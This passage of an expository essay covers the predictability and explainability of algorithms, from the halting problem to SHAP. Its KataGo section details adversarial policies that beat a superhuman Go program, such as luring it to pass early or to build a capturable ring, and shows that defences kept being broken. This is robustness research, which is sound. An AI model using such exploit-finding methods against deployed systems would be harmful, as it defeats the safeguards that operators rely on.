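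The British Museum algorithm's proofs are just as hard to foresee, so the difficulty did not come from the program's being a heuristic. Today an assessor can predict either kind of procedure equally well by running a copy on a second computer. A regulator could, for example, feed a lending program a thousand invented applicants and record each decision. The copy needs the same code, data and starting value for any random choices. If the program stops at a time limit, the copy also needs a computer of the same speed, because a faster one may search further and choose differently. This method covers only the inputs someone tries, whereas a proof about the program can cover every possible input.

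### What the halting problem rules out

No general tool can read any program and predict its behaviour without running it, even if the prediction is only whether the program will ever stop. This result goes back to Turing's 1936 paper. Suppose a program H could determine correctly whether any program would stop on any input. A programmer could then use H to build another program, D. Given the text of a program, D uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. D then does the opposite, running forever if H's result is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". If D receives its own text, H's result is about D itself, and D does the opposite. H is wrong either way, so no such H can exist.

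In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. So no tool can determine, for every possible lending program, whether it would ever approve an applicant under 18.

These theorems rule out a single method that gives a correct answer for every possible program. They do not prove that nobody can predict what software will do, though people sometimes read them that way. A tool that may return "don't know" is still possible, and so is a proof about one particular program, such as the proof that A* finds the shortest route. Programmers can also write in a restricted style that makes the property easy to check. For example, a lending program clearly has the property if its first line rejects everyone under 18 and no later line can reverse a rejection.

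The British Museum algorithm stops only if the formula it is given is a theorem. In the sentential calculus, one can use a truth table to predict whether it will stop, without running it. Turing and Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no procedure can make this prediction for every formula in the richer logic that adds "all" and "some".

Many decision systems can't run forever. A credit score adds up a fixed number of terms, and a chess program that searches to a fixed depth examines a finite tree. The obstacle to predicting these systems is the amount of computation required. With a time limit added, the argument about H and D shows that no general method can predict the results of all programs much faster than running them. Individual programs may still have shortcuts. For example, alpha-beta finds the same move as minimax after examining far fewer positions.

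### How guaranteed methods can still surprise

A problem may have many equally good answers. In a city with a square grid of streets, a trip of ten blocks east and ten blocks north has 184,756 shortest routes, each twenty blocks long. The A* algorithm is guaranteed to find one of these routes, but which one it finds depends on details such as the order in which the program stores neighbouring junctions. A software update could therefore change every route the program picks, even though each would still be as short as possible.

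Which of two tied answers a program returns hardly matters to a driver, but it can matter a great deal when the answers affect different people. Suppose a program awards grants to maximise the total score of the winners, and two applicants with equal scores compete for the last grant. Choosing either applicant is optimal. If the program keeps whichever application it read first, who gets the money depends on the order of the file. An assessor should therefore ask how the program breaks ties, because this can't be learned from the proof of optimality.

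Running times can be much more surprising. A complete solver takes a list of constraints and either finds a solution that meets them all or proves that none exists. It usually fills in one value at a time and backtracks, or returns to an earlier choice, when it reaches a contradiction. In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) ran such a solver 10,000 times on the same partly filled 11-by-11 grid, in which each of eleven symbols had to appear once in every row and column. The runs differed only in the random choices the solver made between options that its heuristic rated equally. Half of the runs needed at most one backtrack, but one in 200 had not finished after 100,000.

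A school timetabling problem gave a similar result. About 80% of runs found a timetable within 1,000 backtracks, but 5% had not found one after a million. The solver was complete, so every run would eventually have found one.

Gomes and colleagues described these times with a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the chance that a run takes longer than x falls roughly as C/x^α, where C is a constant and α lies between 0 and 2. If α is 1, runs ten times as long are only ten times as rare. In a normal distribution, a run that far beyond the average would practically never happen. When α is 1 or less, the formula gives an infinite average. The real average is finite, because a grid can be filled in only a finite number of ways, but the measured average kept jumping as the researchers added runs, while the median stayed at one backtrack.

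A short test can therefore mislead. If one run in 200 is extremely long, a trial of 100 runs has about a 60% chance of including no such run. Gomes, Selman and Kautz warn in *Boosting Combinatorial Search Through Randomization* that at any point the next problem may take exponentially longer than any before it.

The remedy is to give up early and start again with new random choices. On the grid puzzle, each attempt has at least an even chance of finishing within one backtrack. If the solver restarts whenever it needs more, the chance that twenty attempts all fail is less than one in a million. Gomes and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to a hundredfold on hard problems, and Wörz and Lorenz later proved that restarts help any procedure whose running times have a long tail. With a fixed limit, however, the solver will restart forever if the puzzle has no solution and proving this takes more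 backtracks than the limit allows. Gradually raising the limit restores the guarantee that the solver will eventually finish.

### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

Anyone who could predict every move of a stronger chess player could play equally well by making those moves. Yet a spectator who has no idea what Garry Kasparov will play next can be almost certain that he will beat an ordinary club player. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, discussed this in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), where he imagined a second player who picks moves at random, with exactly the probabilities that the spectator assigns to Kasparov's moves. The spectator finds this player's moves just as hard to guess, but expects the player to lose. Believing that Kasparov is good at chess therefore means predicting the outcome of the game, which the spectator can do without predicting the moves.

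Under the Elo system for rating chess players, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91% of the available points over many games, with a draw counting as half a point. This prediction doesn't require knowing how either player thinks, so it also works for programs, including heuristic ones with no guarantees. But it assumes that one number can describe a player's strength against every opponent.

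A prediction of this kind is reassuring only if the system is pursuing what its owner wants. The mathematician Norbert Wiener worried about this in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), a 1959 lecture published in *Science*. He argued against the popular view that a machine can do nothing original and so must remain under human control. He allowed that perhaps we cannot build a machine whose behaviour we could never understand, but warned that we may understand it only long after it has finished, too late to intervene.

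In one of Wiener's examples, a program maximises a bottle factory's production, and the owner may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. An outsider could predict the unsold bottles without knowing the factory's schedule, because they follow from the program's goal and its skill at pursuing it. Similarly, the law's test of foreseeability concerns the kind of harm rather than every step that led to it. Wiener concluded that, before starting a machine we can't interrupt, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

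Wiener's main evidence for originality was a checkers program, written by Arthur Samuel of IBM, that learned from experience until it could beat him. Samuel's paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reports that the program could learn to outplay him in eight to ten hours of machine time. It started with the rules, a sense of direction, and an incomplete list of features that might matter, but not the weight to give each one.

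Samuel replied in *Science* in September 1960. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he denies that a machine has a will and insists that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He holds that any intentions the machine appears to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer set.

Samuel was largely explaining where the program's behaviour came from, while Wiener was asking whether anyone could foresee it in time. Samuel could be right that the code and the games determined every move and still have no idea which move would beat him. Wiener therefore had the better case on prediction, and Samuel's own program was evidence for it. Samuel never gave way on the wider danger. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's late fears about automation almost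 paranoid and said that events had shown them to be largely unjustified. He was judging the computers of 1981, and his judgement does not address the argument about speed and goals.

### What tests can show about a heuristic

When no proof is available, one can still measure how often a heuristic fails. If it fails on a fraction p of all cases, the chance that it passes n randomly drawn tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, that chance is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and it is lower for any larger p. If a system passes all 3,000 tests, a statistician can therefore state with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1%.

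If a system passes every test, the upper bound on its failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests. A bound of one in a million therefore requires three million tests without a failure. A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%. A bound of 0.1% still allows up to a thousand failures a year in a system that makes a million decisions a year.

The calculation needs no information about how the system works, so it applies to a neural network as well as to a hand-written rule. But it is valid only if the testers draw the cases at random from the same population as the future cases and can recognise a failure. If only 30 of the 3,000 test cases involve applicants over 80, the upper bound on the failure rate for that group is nearly 10%. If the vendor updates the system, the old results describe a program that is no longer in use. If engineers repair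 the failures and then run the same tests again, a perfect score is weak evidence, because they have fitted the system to those cases.

In all these situations the cases change by accident or carelessness. It's worse when an opponent gets to choose them.

### Go programs that lose to weak players

KataGo is a freely available Go program that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it. Each attacker played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It had no access to the numbers inside KataGo's network, but it could give the network any position and observe the output.

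The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo used its network without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

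A second attacker, trained against the repaired version, lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo searched 4,096 steps, or "visits", per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. More search helped the original KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits per move, which takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware.

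The attackers beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but they were bad at Go and lost to human amateurs. Ratings can't describe this cycle because they put every player on a single scale. KataGo didn't predict its losses either. For most of a typical game, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring. One member of the team, a strong Go player, learned the attack from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

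As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited this weakness in KataGo before, although people had used the program since 2019. A tester who sampled 3,000 ordinary games against amateurs might well have seen no losses and calculated an upper bound of 0.1% on its loss rate. That bound would have been valid for games of that kind but useless for predicting games against someone who knew how to exploit the weakness.

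KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The old attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo versions and two other defences. One of these defences was nine rounds of training in which an attacker and a defender took turns learning to beat each other. The table adds some results from *Beyond the Board* (a summary of the project) and *Iterated adversarial training* (a page on the project's website).

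| Defended program | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift": KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by an attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
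| After nine rounds | Ring, by the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

The other defence replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, a quite different design, which also lost to ring attacks. The two defences that trained KataGo on attacks protected it against known attacks, but Tseng and colleagues then found new ones that beat it. As the last row shows, the nine rounds of training still helped, because the separate attacker almost always lost once KataGo searched more deeply. Training on attacks also increased the computing power needed to develop new ones. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose to measure a system's robustness partly by how much computing power it takes to train a successful attacker. This gives an assessor a useful second figure beside the ordinary failure rate, though it can reflect only the attacks that somebody has tried.

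A guarantee doesn't have this weakness. In the small game of the previous section, move C is worth at least 4 whatever the opponent does, even if the opponent has studied the program for years. KataGo was trained by self-play, in which a program trains against itself. Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but the proof doesn't cover the training KataGo actually had, and KataGo was exploitable.

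### When to trust a trained intuition

Psychologists have faced the same question about human experts. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, known for studying the errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, known for studying its successes, agreed that expert intuition can be trusted only when two conditions hold. The situation must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had a good opportunity to learn them through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighters and intensive care nurses often meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters usually don't, even with long experience. Kahneman and Klein also warned that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right.

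They were writing about people, but the two conditions also apply well to learned heuristics. Suppose a bank trains a program on its past loans. The first condition may partly hold, since income and debts help predict who will repay. The second holds only for applicants who received a loan, because the bank never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. The program has had no feedback on those people, so its estimates for similar applicants deserve less trust.

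KataGo seems to meet the conditions for Go in general, but it probably had very little practice with large rings. The rules of Go never change, every game ends with a clear result, and the program has played an enormous number of games. It played them against itself, though, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that facing only an opponent that plays the same way discouraged it from exploring. Kahneman and Klein noticed something similar in professionals, who may have real skill in some of their tasks and none in others that look much the same. An assessor should therefore apply the conditions to each kind of case separately, rather than ask whether the program is good at Go overall.

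### Predicting language models

Language models get a great deal of practice with immediate feedback, at first only in predicting the next word of a text. They are fairly predictable at this task. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 snapshots of models at various stages of training. Three simple measures together accounted for up to 98% of the variation in the probability a model gave to a word: how common the word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to the rest of the passage. Models with three different internal designs went through the same phases as they learned.

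The largest of these models had 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the result concerns ordinary words in ordinary sentences. Users can't use it to predict whether an answer will be right. In "The patient can safely take 50 milligrams", nearly every word is easy to predict, but whether the sentence is true depends on the number.

Users need to know whether the model will succeed on their particular question. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Lexin Zhou and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) studied this in GPT-4 and earlier models. Questions that people found easy were generally easier for the models too. But the models were not completely reliable at any level of difficulty, and they sometimes failed simple questions while solving much harder ones. The older models often avoided questions they couldn't answer, while the newer ones more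 often gave wrong answers that looked sensible, and people who checked the answers frequently missed the errors. These models are long out of date, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems. The method is still useful because it compares people's expectations with the model's results, question by question.

Trained predictors can be more accurate than a user's impression. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou and another group of colleagues rated questions on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge a question needs and how unusual it is. A separate program then learned from a model's past results which ratings go with success. Microsoft, which took part in the work, reported that the forecasts were right about 88% of the time for models such as GPT-4o. The forecasts also held up better on unfamiliar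 kinds of tasks than those from programs trained directly on the text of the questions.

An assessor should compare a predictor's accuracy, such as 88%, with how often the model succeeds. If the model answers 85% of questions correctly, someone who always predicts success will be right 85% of the time but never identify a failure. The assessor should therefore ask what share of failures the predictor catches and how many correct answers it wrongly flags.

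Another approach is to look inside the model. *No Answer Needed* (2025), by Iván Vicente Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, recorded the activity in a model's network after it had read a question but before it began to answer. A simple formula, fitted to this activity on trivia questions, could predict whether the answer would be right. It also worked on other kinds of factual questions, and did better than asking the model how confident it was. It did much worse on questions that needed mathematical reasoning, perhaps because a model may have or lack a fact from the start, while the success of a long calculation depends on steps it hasn't taken yet.

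A language model can give different answers to the same question, partly by design. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software usually uses these probabilities to draw one at random, so two runs soon diverge. Users of some systems can turn off this randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always choose the most probable token, but the answers often still differ.

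The remaining variation comes from rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result back to 100, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Commercial systems process many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a group can change the order of the additions. When two tokens have almost the same probability, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the output may then change.

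Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They gave an open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the team rewrote the software so that the order of the additions no longer depended on other users' requests, all 1,000 responses were identical, but the system ran more slowly.

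An organisation that controls its own software can make a language model's answers repeatable. It can then find out exactly what the model will answer on a given input by running it beforehand, as with any other program. If the wording changes even slightly, the earlier run doesn't predict the new answer.

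## Explaining a decision that comes with a guarantee

Anyone who can run a copy of a program can find out what it will decide, but people affected by the decision usually want to know why. They may want a proof that the decision is correct, a contrastive explanation of why it beat a particular alternative, or an understanding they can apply to the next case without consulting the system again. A guarantee supplies the proof and often makes the contrastive explanation easy to compute, but it may leave people with no such understanding.

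In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Broniatowski (2021) separates the mechanism behind an output from what the output means to the person who has to act on it. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the mechanism may be that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow. To the driver, the light means that the car should go to a mechanic, but neither explanation proves that the engine has a fault.

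### A dispatch plan and its certificate

A dispatcher has two crews and two calls, and wants the lowest total travel time.

| | Call 1 | Call 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Crew 1 | 4 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Crew 2 | 5 minutes | 9 minutes |

If crew 1 takes call 1 and crew 2 takes call 2, the total is 4 + 9 = 13 minutes. If they swap calls, it is 6 + 5 = 11 minutes, so the best plan doesn't send crew 1 to its nearest call.

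With two crews and two calls, anyone can check the answer by trying both plans. With twenty of each, there are about 2.4 quintillion plans, so the dispatcher needs a certificate. This is extra output that lets someone check the result without trusting the program or running it again. For this kind of problem, the certificate is a list of numbers called prices, though no money is involved. In the two-crew example, crew 1 has a price of 0, crew 2 a price of 1, call 1 a price of 4 and call 2 a price of 6.

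To check the certificate, the dispatcher adds the two prices for each possible pair and compares the sum with the travel time. The sums are 4 and 6 for crew 1, and 5 and 7 for crew 2, and none exceeds the time in the table. Every plan uses each crew and each call once, so its total time must be at least the sum of all four prices, which is 11. The proposed plan takes 11 minutes, so no plan is faster. With twenty crews, the same check takes 400 comparisons and some addition.

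The prices prove that the plan is best, but they explain it poorly, because other prices would prove it just as well. If call 1 had a price of 2 and crew 2 a price of 3, no pair's prices would add up to more than its travel time, and the total would still be 11. Someone who asks why call 1 has a price of 4 will therefore learn about one version of the proof but very little about the calls.

### "Why not crew 1 to call 1?"

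The driver of crew 1 may well ask why the crew didn't go to the call only four minutes away. The system can show why by forcing that choice and finding the best plan that includes it. Crew 2 then has to take call 2, and the total rises to 13 minutes.

The table also shows why. Crew 1 is one minute faster than crew 2 to call 1 but three minutes faster to call 2, so sending it to call 2 saves more time. The next time there are two crews and two calls, the driver can compare the differences between the crews instead of looking for the nearest call. With twenty crews, sending one to a different call may mean reassigning several others, and there may be no explanation much shorter than the list of changes.

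Researchers in automated planning, where programs choose sequences of actions, use the same method. A person names an alternative, the software adds it to the problem as a constraint, and the planner solves the problem again. If the new plan is worse, the difference between the plans is the explanation. If it is equally good, the original choice only broke a tie. If no plan satisfies the constraint, the explanation is the facts that rule it out. For example, crew 1 can't go to call 1 if call 2 needs cutting equipment and only crew 1 carries it.

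The comparison is conclusive only if the planner is guaranteed to find the best plan both times. With a heuristic planner, the forced plan may turn out better than the original, which would mean the original was a mistake. Each question also requires another run of the planner and has to be worded carefully. If someone asks why a van didn't use the bridge, a planner required only to include the bridge could send the van across and straight back, then continue with the old plan. The person has to specify what using the bridge was supposed to achieve.

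A dispatcher could avoid most of this by always taking the shortest trip first. That rule sends crew 1 to call 1 and leaves crew 2 with the nine-minute trip, for a total of 13 minutes. This heuristic is far easier to explain than the best plan, because "crew 1 was four minutes away" fully explains the choice. In this example, the belief that algorithms are explainable and heuristics are not is backwards. But the rule can also make the total travel time much longer than necessary. If crew 2 were 60 minutes from call 2, the rule would produce a total of 64 minutes, while the best plan would still take 11.

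### A proof of almost 200 terabytes

Some certificates are far too long for anyone to read. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers for which a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that this can be done for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825.

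"Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer" proves that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can each be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers satisfying a² + b² = c² are all the same colour, and that this is impossible for 1 to 7,825. For 7,824 the proof is a colouring that works, which a computer can check in a second. For 7,825 the proof had to rule out every colouring, and the number of colourings has 2,356 digits. A program split the problem into a million cases and finished in about two days on 800 processor cores. The program used heuristics to choose the splits, and tuning them cut the estimated work from 300,000 processor hours to 35,000.

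The full proof is almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can regenerate it in about 13,000 processor hours. Checking it then takes about 16,000 more. Later that year, *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) described a second check, which used a formally verified checker and took 2,608 processor days. That check doesn't establish that the logical formula correctly expresses the question about triples, but the program that writes the formula has only 19 lines, so a person can inspect it.

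There is little doubt, then, that the result is true. But Heule and colleagues say that to a human, proofs of this kind are "a giant heap of random information", and they left open whether a readable proof exists.

They did find a short reason why the colouring fails at 7,825. After they fixed the colour of one number, 2,304 numbers had the same colour in every valid colouring up to 7,824. Among these, 5,180 and 5,865 always share one colour, while 625 and 7,800 always share the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can be neither red nor blue. This answers the question "why not red?" well, and anyone can check the arithmetic. It doesn't explain why those four numbers always have those colours, which is known only from the search. It also doesn't help anyone work out where the colouring would fail with three colours.

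### What chess players learn from perfect play

An endgame tablebase gives the correct result for every chess position with a certain set of pieces. A program builds it backwards, marking every checkmate, then every position in which a player can checkmate in one move, then every position in which the opponent can't avoid one of those, and so on. The complete tables for seven pieces take up 18.4 terabytes. Silver (2022), in *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases*, reported that the researcher Marc Bourzutschky had computed part of the eight-piece set, which would need more than 700 terabytes in full.

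In one of these eight-piece positions, White needs 273 perfect moves to reach a clearly winning position. The white king takes 129 moves to go round behind the pawns and down the board. It then returns the same way and crosses to the other side, where it corners the black king and wins a bishop. Silver, a strong amateur player, can describe the route, but the only reason he gives for it is a joke that it is obvious.

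Each move in such an ending has a contrastive explanation of a sort, a reason to play it rather than another move. In a game from the 1998 World Under-18 Championship, Black had exactly one winning move, which led to mate in 370. The reason to play it was that every other move gave up the win, but a player would have to follow an enormous number of variations to see this. A chess engine with only the six-piece tables used heuristics to choose the right move within a minute, but it rated Black's position as just slightly better and did not identify the move as winning.

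People have still learned a good deal from the tables. Some of it is fact. The tables show that two bishops beat a knight in more than 90% of positions, though players used to think they generally could not. Other discoveries are ideas that a person can grasp once someone points them out. Silver describes a composed puzzle whose published solution ends when Black captures a queen, leaving White in stalemate and the game drawn. According to the tablebase, Black wins by leaving the queen alone, an option nobody had considered because it was so contrary to instinct.

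Players have also learned whole techniques. In the late 1970s the American grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win with a queen against a rook, playing a computer that used a table to defend perfectly, but couldn't do it within the fifty moves the rules allow. He studied the ending for a couple of weeks, tried again, and won on the fiftieth move. According to an anecdote in ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales*, Peter Leko, later a challenger for the world championship, worked out a winning strategy in his head overnight as a boy and then beat the computer with flawless play. The grandmaster John Nunn went through tables systematically and wrote books of practical advice on endings.

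A perfect win with a queen against a rook takes at most 31 moves, and a player can divide it into stages, such as driving the king to the edge and then separating it from the rook. Browne's win was far from perfect but good enough. Someone who wants to understand a guaranteed method may do better to look for a simpler method that usually works than to memorise the perfect moves.

### Explanations of classifiers that come with a proof

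An explanation can come with a guarantee even when the decision does not. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) study classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories such as "approve" and "reject". One of their examples is a rule with three yes-or-no inputs, which could represent a lender's policy. The lender approves anyone who has a guarantor or has both a job and savings. It rejects an applicant who has a job but neither savings nor a guarantor.

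An *abductive explanation* is a set of input values that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are, and that would lose this guarantee if any value were removed. Here it is the lack of savings and the lack of a guarantor. The job is not included because the lender would have rejected this applicant with or without a job.

To find such a set, a program starts with every input fixed and releases them one at a time. After each release, a solver looks for values of the released inputs that would change the output. If it finds any, the program fixes the last input again. Releasing the job cannot change the output, so it stays released. Releasing the savings or the guarantor would allow an approval, so the program fixes each of them again. Trying the inputs in a different order may give a different, possibly shorter, set.

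In this research, a *contrastive explanation* is a set of inputs that could reverse the decision if they changed, again with no unnecessary inputs. Either savings or a guarantor alone would be enough. Ignatiev and colleagues also state which inputs have to stay the same. Savings lead to approval as long as the applicant keeps the job, while a guarantor leads to approval regardless of the other two inputs. Without this information, an applicant might build up savings, leave the job to live on them, and be rejected again.

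All these statements are proved facts about the classifier, but they don't show that the rejection was right.

Ignatiev and colleagues tested their method on 3,755 decisions from 21 public datasets, using a laptop. For classifiers made of many small decision trees, an abductive explanation took 1.5 seconds on average and a contrastive one 0.8 seconds. The method also worked on neural networks, but the largest had only 1,121 adjustable numbers, whereas a language model has billions. The program needs roughly one solver run for each input, but a single run can be extremely hard because the solver must rule out every combination of the released inputs. A more demanding kind of explanation, which lists all the closest cases with a different outcome, hit the five-minute limit in 428 of the 3,755 cases.

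Abductive explanations can also be too long. The datasets had 27 inputs on average, and abductive explanations for the neural networks averaged almost 20. A rejected applicant who receives a list of 20 facts that together guaranteed the rejection has a correct explanation but probably not a useful one. The sets of inputs to change were much smaller, averaging about two. In *The Explanation Game*, Watson and Floridi treat accuracy, simplicity and relevance as goals that an explanation has to balance, and the best balance depends on what the person wants to do. An applicant who hopes to succeed next time needs the short list of inputs to change, while an auditor who wants to rule out any influence of the applicant's sex on this decision needs the longer abductive explanation.

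### LIME and SHAP

Most people who explain classifiers use estimated scores instead of proofs. LIME makes many random variations of the case, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The weights serve as scores for the inputs. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to estimate how much each input moves the output away from its average.

These scores can be very useful for finding faults. Watson and Floridi describe an image classifier that labelled its training pictures perfectly but mislabelled every horse in a new set. In the training data, all the horse pictures and no others carried a small watermark, and the classifier had learned to recognise the watermark. Scores that highlight it can alert a developer to this mistake, even if they are only approximate.

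LIME's scores can change from one run to the next because it chooses the variations at random, as *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found that SHAP is more stable, and that its versions designed for particular types of model also need less computation. The two tools can disagree. In *Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation* (2026), both ranked the case's predicted class as the most influential input on only two of seven datasets.

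A deeper objection to SHAP would apply even if it computed its scores exactly. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a counterexample small enough to work through by hand.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The case to explain is the top row. Input 1 alone fixes the output, because the output is 1 whenever input 1 is 1. Input 2 makes no difference unless input 1 changes.

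SHAP's formula starts from the average output, which is 0.75, and reveals the inputs one at a time in every possible order. If input 1 comes first, the average rises to 1, a gain of 0.25, and revealing input 2 then adds nothing. If input 2 comes first, the average rises to 1.25, a gain of 0.5, and revealing input 1 brings it down to 1, a loss of 0.25. Each input's score is the average change it makes over the two orders. Input 1 therefore scores (0.25 − 0.25)/2 = 0, even though it fixes the output, and input 2 gets all the credit, (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25, even though it is irrelevant.

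SHAP scores divide up the gap between this output and the average, and the two scores do add up to that gap, 0.25. They aren't meant to show which inputs fix the output. But most people who see a score of zero for input 1 will conclude that it didn't matter, when changing it is the only way to change the output. Létoffé and colleagues show that the problem also occurs in models whose output varies smoothly, so it isn't limited to small tables.

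They propose keeping the game-theory formula but changing what it measures. A set of inputs is worth 1 if it fixes the output and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, input 1 then scores 1 and input 2 scores 0. They compared the two methods' rankings of the most important inputs on eleven datasets, and the average overlap ranged from 0 to 0.84, where 1 means identical rankings. They conclude that the rankings have essentially no correlation, which seems too strong given the high figures for some of the smaller problems. The new scores were also estimated from a sample of the classifier's behaviour.

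Exact scores take a lot of computation under either definition, because the general formula considers every subset of the inputs, and 30 inputs have more than a billion subsets. Both tools therefore approximate the scores. On images of handwritten digits, SHAP averaged 281 seconds per case and the alternative averaged 49, but SHAP was faster on several small datasets.

### Simple rules that people can't follow

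Most public decisions are hard to explain for reasons other than the amount of computation they require. In *The Relations Between Pedagogical and Scientific Explanations of Algorithms*, Pégny (2020) examined systems in the French administration, working with the government team that helps agencies apply the legal right to an explanation. One system matches donated hearts with patients. Its code is mostly a list of if-then rules that compute a score. For example, a patient keeps all their points if the donor's age is within 15 years of their own, loses some as the gap widens, and loses them all if the gap exceeds 40 years.

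A programmer could check that the system applies these rules correctly to every patient, but most patients couldn't follow the result. The system uses about 40 variables, and one source told Pégny that surgeons who regularly deal with it remember 10 to 20 of them. Many are specialist measurements. Pégny was puzzled to find a measure of kidney function in a formula for heart transplants, until a researcher explained that kidney failure is dangerous in itself and that a failing heart damages the kidneys. An official could tell a patient exactly how many points each measurement was worth, and what would happen if it changed, without the patient understanding any of it.

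Patients may also ask why the rules are as they are. An earlier system gave priority to emergencies, but death rates then became higher among the less critical patients. The current rules favour patients under 18 because that is the legal age of majority, not for a medical reason. The public documentation lists these thresholds without explaining them. A proof that the program follows its specification can't supply the reasons, because they concern the choice of specification. The same is true of the dispatch plan. The person at call 1 waits five minutes instead of four so that the other caller waits six instead of nine, and may reasonably ask who decided to weigh everyone's waiting time equally.

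People can fail to understand a calculation even when it uses only ordinary arithmetic. A member of the French parliament said he had never managed to understand how his housing tax was calculated, although the rules and rates were fixed. The calculation started from the state's own estimate of what a home could be rented for, which was sometimes far from the market value.

Pégny calls these case studies preliminary, and nobody systematically tested what people understood after an explanation, so the studies can't show how common each difficulty is. They include one direct comparison between a supposedly transparent model and a more complex one. The developers of a system that predicts which ships are likely to have accidents first tried a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that is the textbook example of an explainable program. It grew to 49 levels, and the developers struggled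 to see how any one factor affected a ship's score. They replaced it with a more complex model. Their own data scientist found parts of it obscure, but it made the effect of each factor much easier to show. The ship inspectors hardly looked at a written list of rules that approximated the model, and wanted to know instead how the score would change if the ship were shorter.

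## Explaining a decision that rests on a heuristic

A decision that rests on a heuristic comes without a proof that it is correct, but people can still explain how the system reached it. If a person wrote the heuristic, the explanation may simply be the rule itself. If training produced the heuristic, researchers first have to find it inside the network, and they don't always agree on what they have found.

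### Three questions about chest pain

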